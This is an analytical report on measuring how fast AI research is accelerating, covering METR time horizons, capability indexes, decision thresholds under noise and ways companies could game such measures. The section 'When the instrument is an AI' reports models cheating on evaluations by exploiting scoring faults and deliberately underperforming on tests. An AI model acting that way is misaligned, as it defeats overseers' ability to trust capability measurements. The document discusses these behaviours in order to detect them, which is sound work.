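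Using release dates for every model avoids the errors of mixed dating, but it can still create a false acceleration. Suppose a company finishes training two models a year apart, and the later one scores 15 points higher. It spends six months preparing the earlier model for release and two months preparing the later one. The releases are eight months apart, so the pace looks like 22.5 points a year, 1.5 times the true figure. Longer safety testing of the later model would make progress look slower than it was. Dating models by the end of training avoids both errors, but outsiders rarely know those dates.

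### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In their example, they spread 600 models over a decade and gave each one scores on a quarter of 30 benchmarks. They made capability grow two, four or eight times as fast from a chosen date, and measured how long the method took to detect the change.

With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, it detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

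A single company should not expect to notice a doubling that quickly. Six hundred models in ten years is five a month, so the method had 10 to 15 new models to work with, far more than one developer is likely to train in that time. A company can partly make up for having fewer models by waiting, because the old and new trends move further apart over time. After three months at double the usual pace, the best model is only 0.14 units above the old trend, which is the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on this scale.

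The method also raises many false alarms. On data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an assessor runs 100 checks, progress has sped up in 20 of them, and the method catches all 20. It would also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so most alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag cases for investigation.

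### What a time horizon measures

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. For some tasks it uses experts' estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

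On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against several misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. It also does not mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers to a project, so someone who already knows it would need less time.

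Time horizons grow exponentially, so the acceleration multiple is the old doubling time divided by the new one. If the doubling time falls from about seven months to four, as METR thought it might have in 2024, the multiple is 7 / 4, or 1.75x. In January 2026 METR used a new set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The multiple is then 2.3x against a reference doubling time of 207 days, or 2.2x against the 196 days METR found for its whole series. The second figure probably understates the acceleration because the whole series includes the faster years since 2024. METR had not retested its oldest models on the new tasks, so it used their old results.

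Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He also calls the tasks unrealistic, because a computer scores them all and they rarely involve scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. These are good reasons not to read a one-day horizon as the ability to do a day of somebody's job, but they matter less for an acceleration multiple. If METR's professionals took three times as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Errors that vary with task length matter more. If the times are right for short tasks but double what they should be for tasks of more than a day, the trend gains one false doubling as models pass that length.

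### When models outgrow the tests

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if some tasks are too hard for it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had a horizon of about three hours. Treating GPT-5's figure as exact, the interval for Opus 4.6 alone allows anything from a slowdown to a fivefold acceleration:

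| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings since GPT-5 | Months per doubling | Multiple against a seven-month reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.7 | 8.1 | 0.9x |
| 12 hours | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.3x |
| 66 hours | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.2x |

A trend fitted to many models is steadier than a comparison of two, but the newest model strongly affects the slope because it is the last point on the line. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress if each doubling takes four months.

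Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that models had run out of tasks only at the 50% success level, and that METR could still measure them at 80%. But the two levels can give different results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, while its horizon at 80% was 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

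METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That pace is 1.9x as fast as doubling every seven months and 1.1x as fast as doubling every four. It is only 0.8x as fast as METR's 89-day doubling time from January, but this may not be a real slowdown because the tasks have changed. The newest task-length data for public models therefore fit a pace that has nearly doubled since before 2024, but show little sign of a further doubling since then.

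In the update, METR also tested models on work that a computer can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks a computer can grade is thus poor evidence that a model can choose what to research.

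### The same measure on real research

OpenAI has run a similar test on its own staff's work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It supported this with data on tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

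Naam based his 15-minute estimate of OpenAI's 80% horizon on these data. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the figure at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from capability indexes were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR's newcomers may take up to ten times as long as an expert, but that leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

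OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates without human help for March and October. A curve of METR's kind, fitted to these rates with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
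| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are extrapolated far beyond the data, so they are only indicative, but they are consistent with Naam's claim that this horizon has barely moved. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's latest trend. OpenAI's agents can now do much longer tasks, but they have not become much more reliable on short ones.

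Whether the 50% or 80% time horizon matters more for research speed depends on how easily people can spot a failure. A researcher who sees at once that a training script has crashed loses little time by trying again, so a 50% success rate is useful to her. If she has to redo an analysis to find out whether the agent got it right, even an 80% success rate may save her no time.

Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The average success rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents if staff delegate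 different work. For example, agents would succeed at 52% of tasks if half were monitoring runs and half were writing code to run models, and at 63% if monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks.

### Early warning and confirmation

Task length suits an early warning because an assessor can measure it on a single model, although an evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. An index slope is better as confirmation because it measures the pace of progress, but it requires scores from several models that came after the change. METR found that Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, but published this finding 13 months after that date.

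Nobody knows how much acceleration a given task length corresponds to. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that a horizon of six months, or about 1,000 working hours, would probably be enough to roughly double the pace of a company's research. METR estimated nearly that much acceleration at Anthropic when the best public models had horizons of about 40 hours. Anthropic's unreleased models may have longer horizons, and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up, but the six-month guess still looks much too high. A company would be safer with a low warning level, such as starting a review when its agents complete half of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks in October.

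The warning and the confirmation should also come from separate measurements. Forecasters often calculate time horizons from index scores, counting every five points on Epoch's index as one doubling. A horizon calculated this way can't confirm the index, so the confirmation should use a measured one. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to have made six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Todd calculated that its 80% horizon should then be about six hours, and said in advance that this was something to watch. One of Naam's articles gives METR's measurement as three hours and the other gives it as four, and both figures suggest a smaller jump than the index did.

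## Deciding whether the threshold is crossed when estimates are noisy

METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, according to The Indian Express. If a developer had to act once its pace of progress reached 2x, this estimate would fall just short, but the interval includes values well above and below 2x. Whether the developer had to act would depend on how sure it must be that it has reached 2x, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specify a confidence level for the size of a speed-up.

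### Four rules, one estimate

The table applies four possible rules to METR's estimate. The last column gives the true pace at which each rule would trigger half the time, assuming later intervals have the same proportions as METR's.

| Act if | Result for 1.9x (1.5x–2.8x) | Pace at which the rule triggers half the time |
|---|---|---|
| The lower end of the interval is at least 2x | Don't act | About 2.5x |
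| The estimate is at least 2x | Don't act | 2x |
| The chance of being over 2x is at least 20% | Act | About 1.7x |
| The upper end of the interval is at least 2x | Act | About 1.4x |

A company that waits for the lower end of the interval to reach 2x is in effect using a threshold of 2.5x, and one that acts once the upper end reaches 2x is using a threshold of 1.4x. More data would narrow the interval and bring both thresholds closer to 2x.

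Assume that errors in the natural log of the multiple follow a bell curve. The 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x, or 0.405 to 1.030 in logs. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 0.159. The log of 2 is 0.051 above the log of the 1.9x estimate, or 0.32 standard deviations, which leaves a 37% chance that the true pace is above 2x.

METR's interval extends further above 1.9x than below it, even on a log scale. Widening the upper half of the curve to match raises the chance that the threshold has been crossed to 40%, and centring the curve on the middle of the interval, 2.05x, raises it to 56%. If the duties were triggered when crossing is more likely than not, whether they applied would depend on the choice of curve.

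These figures also assume that the assessor had no opinion before seeing the data, but many people did. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Suppose an assessor's earlier best guess was 1.5x, with a 95% range of 1.0x to 2.2x. Combining this with METR's estimate gives 1.73x, with a 13% chance that the true value is above 2x. However, the interval leaves out some doubts about the method. Mowshowitz reports that METR's overall judgement was a pace of roughly 2x, with a range of about 1.3x to 3x, which makes the chance of exceeding 2x about even.

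A similar problem arose with the models Anthropic had in July. According to Zinner, Anthropic's August Risk Report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2x, while METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97x. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Both views are consistent with a probability of about 40%. A duty would therefore have applied in July if it starts when crossing is plausible, but not if it starts only when crossing is likely.

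### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let p be the probability that the company is over the threshold, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If p is 37%, the company should act if a miss would do more than 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Nobody can measure F and M precisely, but their ratio clearly differs between duties. The ratios below are illustrative.

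| Duty | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act above | At 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller logs and an outside review | 9 times | 10% | Act |
| Stronger protection of model weights | 3 times | 25% | Act |
| Delay to the next training run | Equal | 50% | Don't act |

Logs and reviews are useful even if the pace of progress turns out to be normal. IFP's criterion for near-term policy is that a measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Security costs more, but a company can't take back stolen weights, so failing to detect a real acceleration could do permanent harm.

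Delaying training has serious downsides. Dario Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A false alarm could also let a company with weaker safeguards take the lead, and would postpone benefits such as new medicines. Someone who thinks uncontrolled acceleration could kill millions of people would still consider a missed crossing far worse than a false alarm, and would delay training even if the probability that the threshold had been crossed was much lower than 50%.

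How much a missed crossing matters also depends on how soon the next check comes. Suppose a check misses a company that is progressing at twice the historical rate. If checks happen every three months, the company makes six months of progress at the historical rate before the next one. If they happen yearly, it makes two years of progress. Frequent checks therefore let a company require stronger evidence before treating the threshold as crossed, as long as each check includes new models.

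METR calls Anthropic's threshold an early warning, and agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models was low even though the models might have crossed the threshold. This is a reason to accept weaker evidence of a crossing than for a threshold that marks immediate danger, since waiting for stronger evidence could make the warning too late to be useful.

### What waiting costs

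At 2x, each month of waiting uses up two months of historical progress, and an assessor who wants a precise slope has to wait for several models. Suppose a company's index normally rises 15 points a year and has just started rising 30. It finishes a model every two months, and the scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of two points. Even if the assessor knows the old rate exactly, the multiple is uncertain for most of a year:

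| Models on the new trend | Months from first to last | 95% interval around 2x | Historical progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.9x–3.1x | 8 months |
| 4 | 6 | 1.3x–2.7x | 12 months |
| 5 | 8 | 1.5x–2.5x | 16 months |
| 7 | 12 | 1.7x–2.3x | 24 months |

After two years' worth of progress, the lower end of the estimated range is still below 2x. It will normally stay there no matter how many models the company trains, because the true pace is exactly 2x.

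In spring 2026, soon after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Todd was in roughly the situation described in the first row. He judged it "too early to tell" whether an acceleration had begun. METR later dated the faster trend from October 2025, so Anthropic had probably been on it for months when he wrote. His caution was reasonable given the public data, but under a rule that required confidence, Anthropic would not have had to do anything.

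OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a much longer wait, because progress must continue at five times the 2024 pace for "several months." If that means six months, the company will make as much progress as it would in two and a half years at the 2024 pace before the indicator is met.

This is the charitable version, because it assumes the pace jumps from 1x to 5x overnight and then stops rising. If the pace instead climbs steadily from 1x to 5x over a year, it averages 3x, and the company makes three years of progress during the climb. The six-month wait at 5x adds another two and a half years, so the trigger comes after five and a half years of progress in 18 months. If the pace keeps rising during the wait, the total is higher. Every month spent checking the result adds at least five more months of progress.

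### Setting the trigger early enough

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to measure the pace of progress, make a decision and build the safeguards before the danger arrives. Multiplying that time by the pace gives the lead needed, in months of progress at the historical rate. If measuring and deciding take four months and building takes 12, a company at normal speed should act when the danger is 16 months of progress away. At 2x, it should act at 32 months, and at 5x, at 80.

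The same reasoning shows how low a threshold on pace must be. Suppose a company wants its safeguards in place when its pace reaches 2x, and its pace is doubling every year, so it was 1x a year earlier. If measuring, deciding and building the safeguards take three months altogether, the company must start when its pace is 1.7x. If they take six months, it must start at 1.4x, and if nine, at 1.2x. If they take a year, it must start at 1x, before there is any acceleration to detect.

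Noise makes the lowest of these triggers impractical. With METR's level of precision, an estimate of 1.4x would have a lower end of about 1.1x, so an assessor could barely distinguish it from no acceleration. An estimate of 1.2x would have a lower end of about 0.95x, which is consistent with no acceleration. A threshold on pace therefore works only for safeguards that a company can finish in about six months, including the time spent on measurement.

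Many safeguards take longer to put in place, including most of those that Clymer and colleagues recommend. They want companies to strengthen controls and security step by step as automation grows, which makes more sense than waiting for a measured doubling. A company can tie this work to a measure that changes earlier than pace, such as task length, or start it now.

One proposal would halt OpenAI's development at a time horizon of two months, or about 333 working hours. In November 2026, the best public models were at about 40 hours and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so that limit was roughly 11 months away. Work on safeguards that take six months would have to begin at a horizon of about 105 hours. Work on safeguards that take two years would have had to begin at about three hours, which GPT-5 had reached in August 2025.

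Anthropic's policy deals with delays in detecting acceleration by letting the company act on what it expects. Its filings show why this is useful. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that such a delay had already happened.

Basing the trigger on expected acceleration removes most of the measurement delay, but it replaces a noisy estimate with a forecast that outsiders can't check. Forecasts need a decision rule too. Each quarter, the company could record how many index points it expects to gain in the next six months, with a range, and give the record to an outside reviewer. If its last four forecasts were all too low, the reviewer should assume that the next one is too.

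### Combining measures that disagree

IFP reports that in August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had set a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up. It is better to ask why the two indices differ than to average them. The geometric mean of a 2x result and a 1x result would be about 1.4x, a pace that neither index had found. If Epoch's index is missing unreleased models, the assessor should rely on Anthropic's for a duty on internal use. If Anthropic's index contains more of the tasks that Anthropic's models are good at, the assessor should trust it less.

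Where the measures cover the same models and nobody can explain the difference, the assessor can count votes. Suppose there are three measures, each of which detects a real doubling 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Act if | False alarms | Real doublings detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure triggers | 27% | 99% |
| Two of three trigger | 3% | 90% |
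| All three trigger | 0.1% | 51% |

The three measures probably aren't independent, which makes a two-of-three rule less reliable. If they always made the same mistakes, the rule would be no better than using one measure. Capability indexes share benchmarks, and staff who are impressed by a new model will both report a higher uplift and give the model more work.

Measures also give different results because some respond to acceleration earlier than others. An assessor should expect task tests, staff trials and changes in what agents may do without approval to show a change before the index does, so an acceleration may be real even if the index doesn't show it yet. These early measures should trigger the less burdensome duties, which lapse if the slope of the index hasn't risen by a set date, say nine months later.

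Full automation is a poor leading indicator. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching staff opinions, the volume of code that agents write and their success on tasks that take people weeks. Opinions and code counts tend to produce overestimates, which is tolerable when a false alarm leads only to an extra review.

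### How long the pace has to last

A persistence requirement makes the company wait until the faster pace has lasted for some time, which filters out lucky discoveries and errors in single models. Requiring two independent alarms in a row would cut the 38% false-alarm rate of Ho and colleagues' acceleration test to 14%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a check in June uses nearly all the same models as a check in March.

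In six months, a company working at 2x its historical pace makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, and at 5x it makes two and a half years' worth. A six-month requirement therefore gives the company the least protection when it is moving fastest. Davidson's warning sign partly avoids this problem by accepting a shorter window when AI is very likely the cause of the acceleration.

Another option is to set a limit on extra progress instead of time. Suppose the company must act once its best model is six months of historical progress ahead of the old trend, or 7.5 points on an index that normally rises 15 points a year. If progress runs at 1.5 times the old rate, the company reaches the limit in a year. At twice the rate it takes six months, and at five times the rate about six weeks. With a scatter of two points, one unusually good score would rarely cross the limit. Factories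 use a similar method, called a cumulative-sum chart, to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

A pace of 1.1x would trigger this rule after five years, so the rule also needs a minimum multiple. One large discovery could also trigger it without a lasting change in pace. That hardly matters for security duties, because a model that is suddenly much more capable needs protection whatever the reason.

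### Writing the rule down first

METR's alternative methods gave multiples between 1.1x and 2.9x, so anyone who picks the method after seeing the results can conclude either that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't. Well-informed people reached different conclusions in the week of Anthropic's announcement. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected to happen. Anthropic's two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the system card covers one model and the declaration covers the company's future progress. But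 without a published standard of proof, outsiders can't tell whether new evidence changed Anthropic's mind or it decided to act on less evidence.

IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to prepare guidelines before they are needed, including risk thresholds and if-then commitments. It doesn't think companies must follow them exactly, and thinks most of the value is in the planning itself. Planning helps, but if the guidelines are loose, a company can choose its standard of proof after seeing the estimate, when it also knows what it would lose by acting.

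Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for their rapid-improvement threshold because predicting such a change takes varied evidence that is hard to specify in advance. They are probably right about forecasts more than a year ahead, but a rule for judging the present pace is easier to write. A company can revise that rule, provided that each revision applies only to data the company hasn't yet seen. The company should also be free to act sooner than the rule requires if it publishes its reasons.

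If a test can't show that a model is below the limit, the rule should require the company to treat the model as over it until a better test is ready. Under a 100-hour limit on time horizons, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have counted as over the limit, because METR's June estimates for it were both above and below 100 hours.

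## How the measures can be gamed

A company can change its reported acceleration multiple without saying anything false, because the multiple depends on choices that reasonable people make differently. Suppose a company's best model gained 10 index points in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. In 2026 its best released model gained 18 points and an unreleased one gained 24. The company can truthfully report 2.4 times its 2023 pace, 1.6 times its 2025 pace or, counting only released models, 1.2 times its 2025 pace. If a duty starts at 2 times, the company's choice of figure determines whether the duty applies.

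The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once authorities use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The software firm that He and colleagues studied hit its target of doubling merged pull requests, but in their main estimate, AI accounted for only part of the rise. Splitting changes into smaller pull requests would have raised the count, though nobody has shown that developers did this to hit the target.

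### Reasons to look fast and reasons to look slow

A company that claims its research is speeding up looks better to investors and recruits. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the same month METR published its estimate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the shares fell below their offer price of $83 within weeks, then recovered to nearly $99. No evidence ties those swings to claims about research speed, but a newly listed company with a volatile share price has an obvious reason to care how fast its research appears to be moving.

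A company can avoid burdensome duties by denying that its research has accelerated. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to improve future models is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, so a 60-day wait would often have lasted until the next model was ready. Duties can also benefit a company. Amodei said delaying the next training run helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

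A company may tell investors and safety reviewers different things, so an assessor should compare what it tells each of them. Zinner did this with Anthropic's share prospectus. In the 10 November version, Anthropic declared the threshold met and removed an earlier sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Prospectus versions stay public, so anyone can spot such an edit. Anthropic's declaration isn't necessarily a boast, because it is also a risk warning, which companies have legal reasons to include.

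A vague statement can mislead even if it is true. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" in Anthropic's August Risk Report covers both 1.2x and the 1.97x that METR calculated. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the phrase to mislead, and it gave METR the figures behind the calculation. Publishing an estimate with a range would have avoided this problem.

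A company's simplest way to avoid reporting acceleration is not to measure it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that a company acting alone may not want to develop or share measures of research automation, because of competition and possible regulatory or reputational consequences. They suggest that companies agree on common measures, perhaps with a government's help.

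### Changing the yardstick

Picking a method after seeing the data biases the estimate by a predictable amount, even if every method is sound. Suppose an assessor tries five methods, each as precise as METR's and with independent errors, and reports the highest result. On average, that result will be about 1.2 times the true value, so a true pace of 1.7x will look like 2.0x. Reporting the lowest would make 2.2x look like 1.8x. The distortion would be smaller in practice, because methods that use the same data have some errors in common. The reference period is the easiest choice to exploit, and an unexplained change in its dates between two reports would be a warning sign.

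Companies often have good reasons to change the benchmark set. Old tests become too easy and, as Sarma and colleagues note, test questions have leaked into training data. But an index that uses different tests for different periods can show a false acceleration. If the same models gain 15 points a year on the old set and 18 on the new one, using the old set for the past and the new set for the present makes progress appear to speed up by 1.2x. The company can prevent this by keeping its old models usable and running them on each new set. Testing models on questions that outsiders write each month or keep secret would also show whether the models had learned the old ones.

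Leaving out unreleased models can change the estimate of a company's pace. METR's published figure for Anthropic rose from 1.7x to 1.9x once it included them. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave only a lower bound of 1.5x for the speed-up. A company may reasonably limit a document about a released model to released models, but readers could mistake its figure for the company's current pace. If companies had to register each large training run with an outsider when it began, an assessor would know which models were missing from an estimate.

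Rewording the threshold is the best-documented way of changing the standard. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels require stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and in 2023 the company promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections and without the promised definition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require Level 4. The original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those capabilities. The main version history didn't mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

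Anthropic also replaced its threshold for entry-level research work two weeks after admitting that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out. The timing looks bad, but the old test had become subjective, and Anthropic declared the replacement met within nine months, so if the change was meant to avoid the threshold, it did so only briefly. Companies wrote these thresholds before anyone knew how AI research would speed up, and they should be free to correct them.

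A company that rewords a threshold can apply the old and new wording to the same data and publish both results, to show whether the change corrects the measure or avoids a duty. If the company would have crossed only the old threshold, the old duties should stay in force until an outsider has reviewed the change. Anthropic already keeps a public archive of former goals from its safety roadmap, with each goal's original wording, the date the company set it and its target date. No comparable record shows whether last year's models would have crossed a new threshold.

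### Moving the credit

Anthropic's doubling test requires AI to plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration, so a company could stay under it by crediting other causes. Even in an honest calculation, AI's share depends on which cause is credited first. Suppose AI alone would make progress 1.4 times as fast, extra chips alone 1.5 times, and the two together 2.1 times. If the assessor credits the chips first, they explain 0.5 of the 1.1 increase and AI explains the remaining 0.6, or 55%. If the assessor credits AI first, its share is only 0.4, or 36%. Averaging the two gives 45%. The company should choose the order before it knows the answer, and its explanation has to match its records of chips and hiring.

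Attributing a speed-up to something other than AI can be legitimate. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced its 2025 speed-up, but it also called its models a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. METR came to a similar view.

A company could also divide research among several models so that no single model crosses the threshold. Five specialised models that each make progress 1.15 times as fast would together double the pace (1.15⁵ is 2.01). This could help under OpenAI's lagging indicator, which depends on whether one model causes the speed-up, but not under Anthropic's doubling test, which measures overall progress. A company could do the same over time by comparing each small update only with the one before it. There is no documented case of either. An assessor can block both by asking how much slower research would be if the company lost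 all its AI tools at once.

A company that wants to look fast can also report its code volume and leave out the results. A commenter on Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift described testing more product ideas in code at lower cost, but finding good ones about as often as before. An assessor can ask experts to grade a random sample of merged changes and check how many are still in use three months later.

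### A survey that leaned towards no

The clearest recorded example of a flawed measurement is a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey when it concluded, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that the model couldn't automate the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several features of the survey that could have pushed the answers towards "no".

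Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Its lowest answer was a chance of less than 50% that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within that time. All 16 people could have put the chance at 40%, and the survey would still have recorded no one who thought it likely.

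Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim.

Following up only with people who gave one of the answers biases a count even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of 16 people think a model meets the threshold and 12 think it doesn't, and a quarter of each group gives the wrong answer because they misread the question. Six people will answer yes, three of them by mistake. If the company clears up misunderstandings only among those six, the count falls to three, because the one person who answered no by mistake is never corrected. Contacting everyone would give the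 correct count of four.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed staff hard. It agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either a "<1%" option or letting respondents enter any percentage.

The choice of survey questions can also inflate the results. METR (2026) found a gap between self-reported speed and value, so a company that wanted a large figure would only need to ask about speed.

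### When the instrument is an AI

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, and acknowledged that this creates a risk. Toner and colleagues describe developers already using AI judges on a massive scale to filter training data, train models to be safe and grade solutions. A model trained on what one AI judge approved may get high ratings from a similar judge for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its work.

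Anthropic's index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the rating models had a fixed tendency to mislabel ordinary work as led by Claude, the February figure would include that error too, so it can explain only about one point of the August figure. Mislabeling could explain much more if they applied a looser standard in August or if the amount of borderline work had grown.

A blind check by people can correct for this. Suppose assessors draw 400 records at random, and the AI rater marks 104 of them (26%) as led by AI. People who can't see those ratings mark 78 of the 104 as led by AI, along with 12 of the other 296, so the corrected share is 90 out of 400, or 22.5%. These people also need to come from outside the teams whose work they rate.

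AI can also affect the calculations used in a measure. Kwa (2026) notes that Claude checked the mathematics behind his estimate of how much Claude helps researchers, and that no second person checked it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the 2026 assessment, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. Using AI for calculations is less worrying than using it for ratings, because a person can redo a calculation and get a definite answer, but someone has to do so.

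Models can distort tests of their own ability in either direction. Evaluators have caught recent models cheating, for example by exploiting faults in the scoring, which is why METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so widely. Researchers have also shown that some models deliberately do badly on a test when a high score would work against a goal they were given. A company can also get a low score by testing a model with poor tools or little computing power.

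Comparing a model's test results with its daily work helps to catch cheating and holding back. A model that cheats on tests should look better on them than when staff use it, and a model that holds back only on tests should look worse. However, tests are tidier than real work, which also makes test scores look better, so a higher test score is only a reason to read the logs. Assessors should test models with the tools and computing budgets that the company's own researchers use.

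### Matching defences to levers

The last column of the table distinguishes what has happened from what is only possible. A documented change in a figure or definition is not evidence that anyone intended to mislead.

| Lever | What would give it away | Defence | On record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reference period afterwards | Dates move between reports | Plan fixed in advance; results for other periods | Periods change the result; no known case of picking one to suit |
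| Changing the benchmark set | Old models have no scores on new tests | Frozen old models, rerun on each new set | No known case |
| Leaving out unreleased models | Estimate jumps when an outsider includes them | Outside register of training runs | Yes, it lowered published figures |
| Rewording the threshold | Old wording gives a different answer | Logged revisions; both wordings applied | Yes, with reasons given |
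| Crediting chips or people | Shares don't match company records | Order of credit fixed in advance; outside access to records | No known case |
| Splitting work among models | Small effect per model, fast overall progress | Count all AI tools together | No known case |
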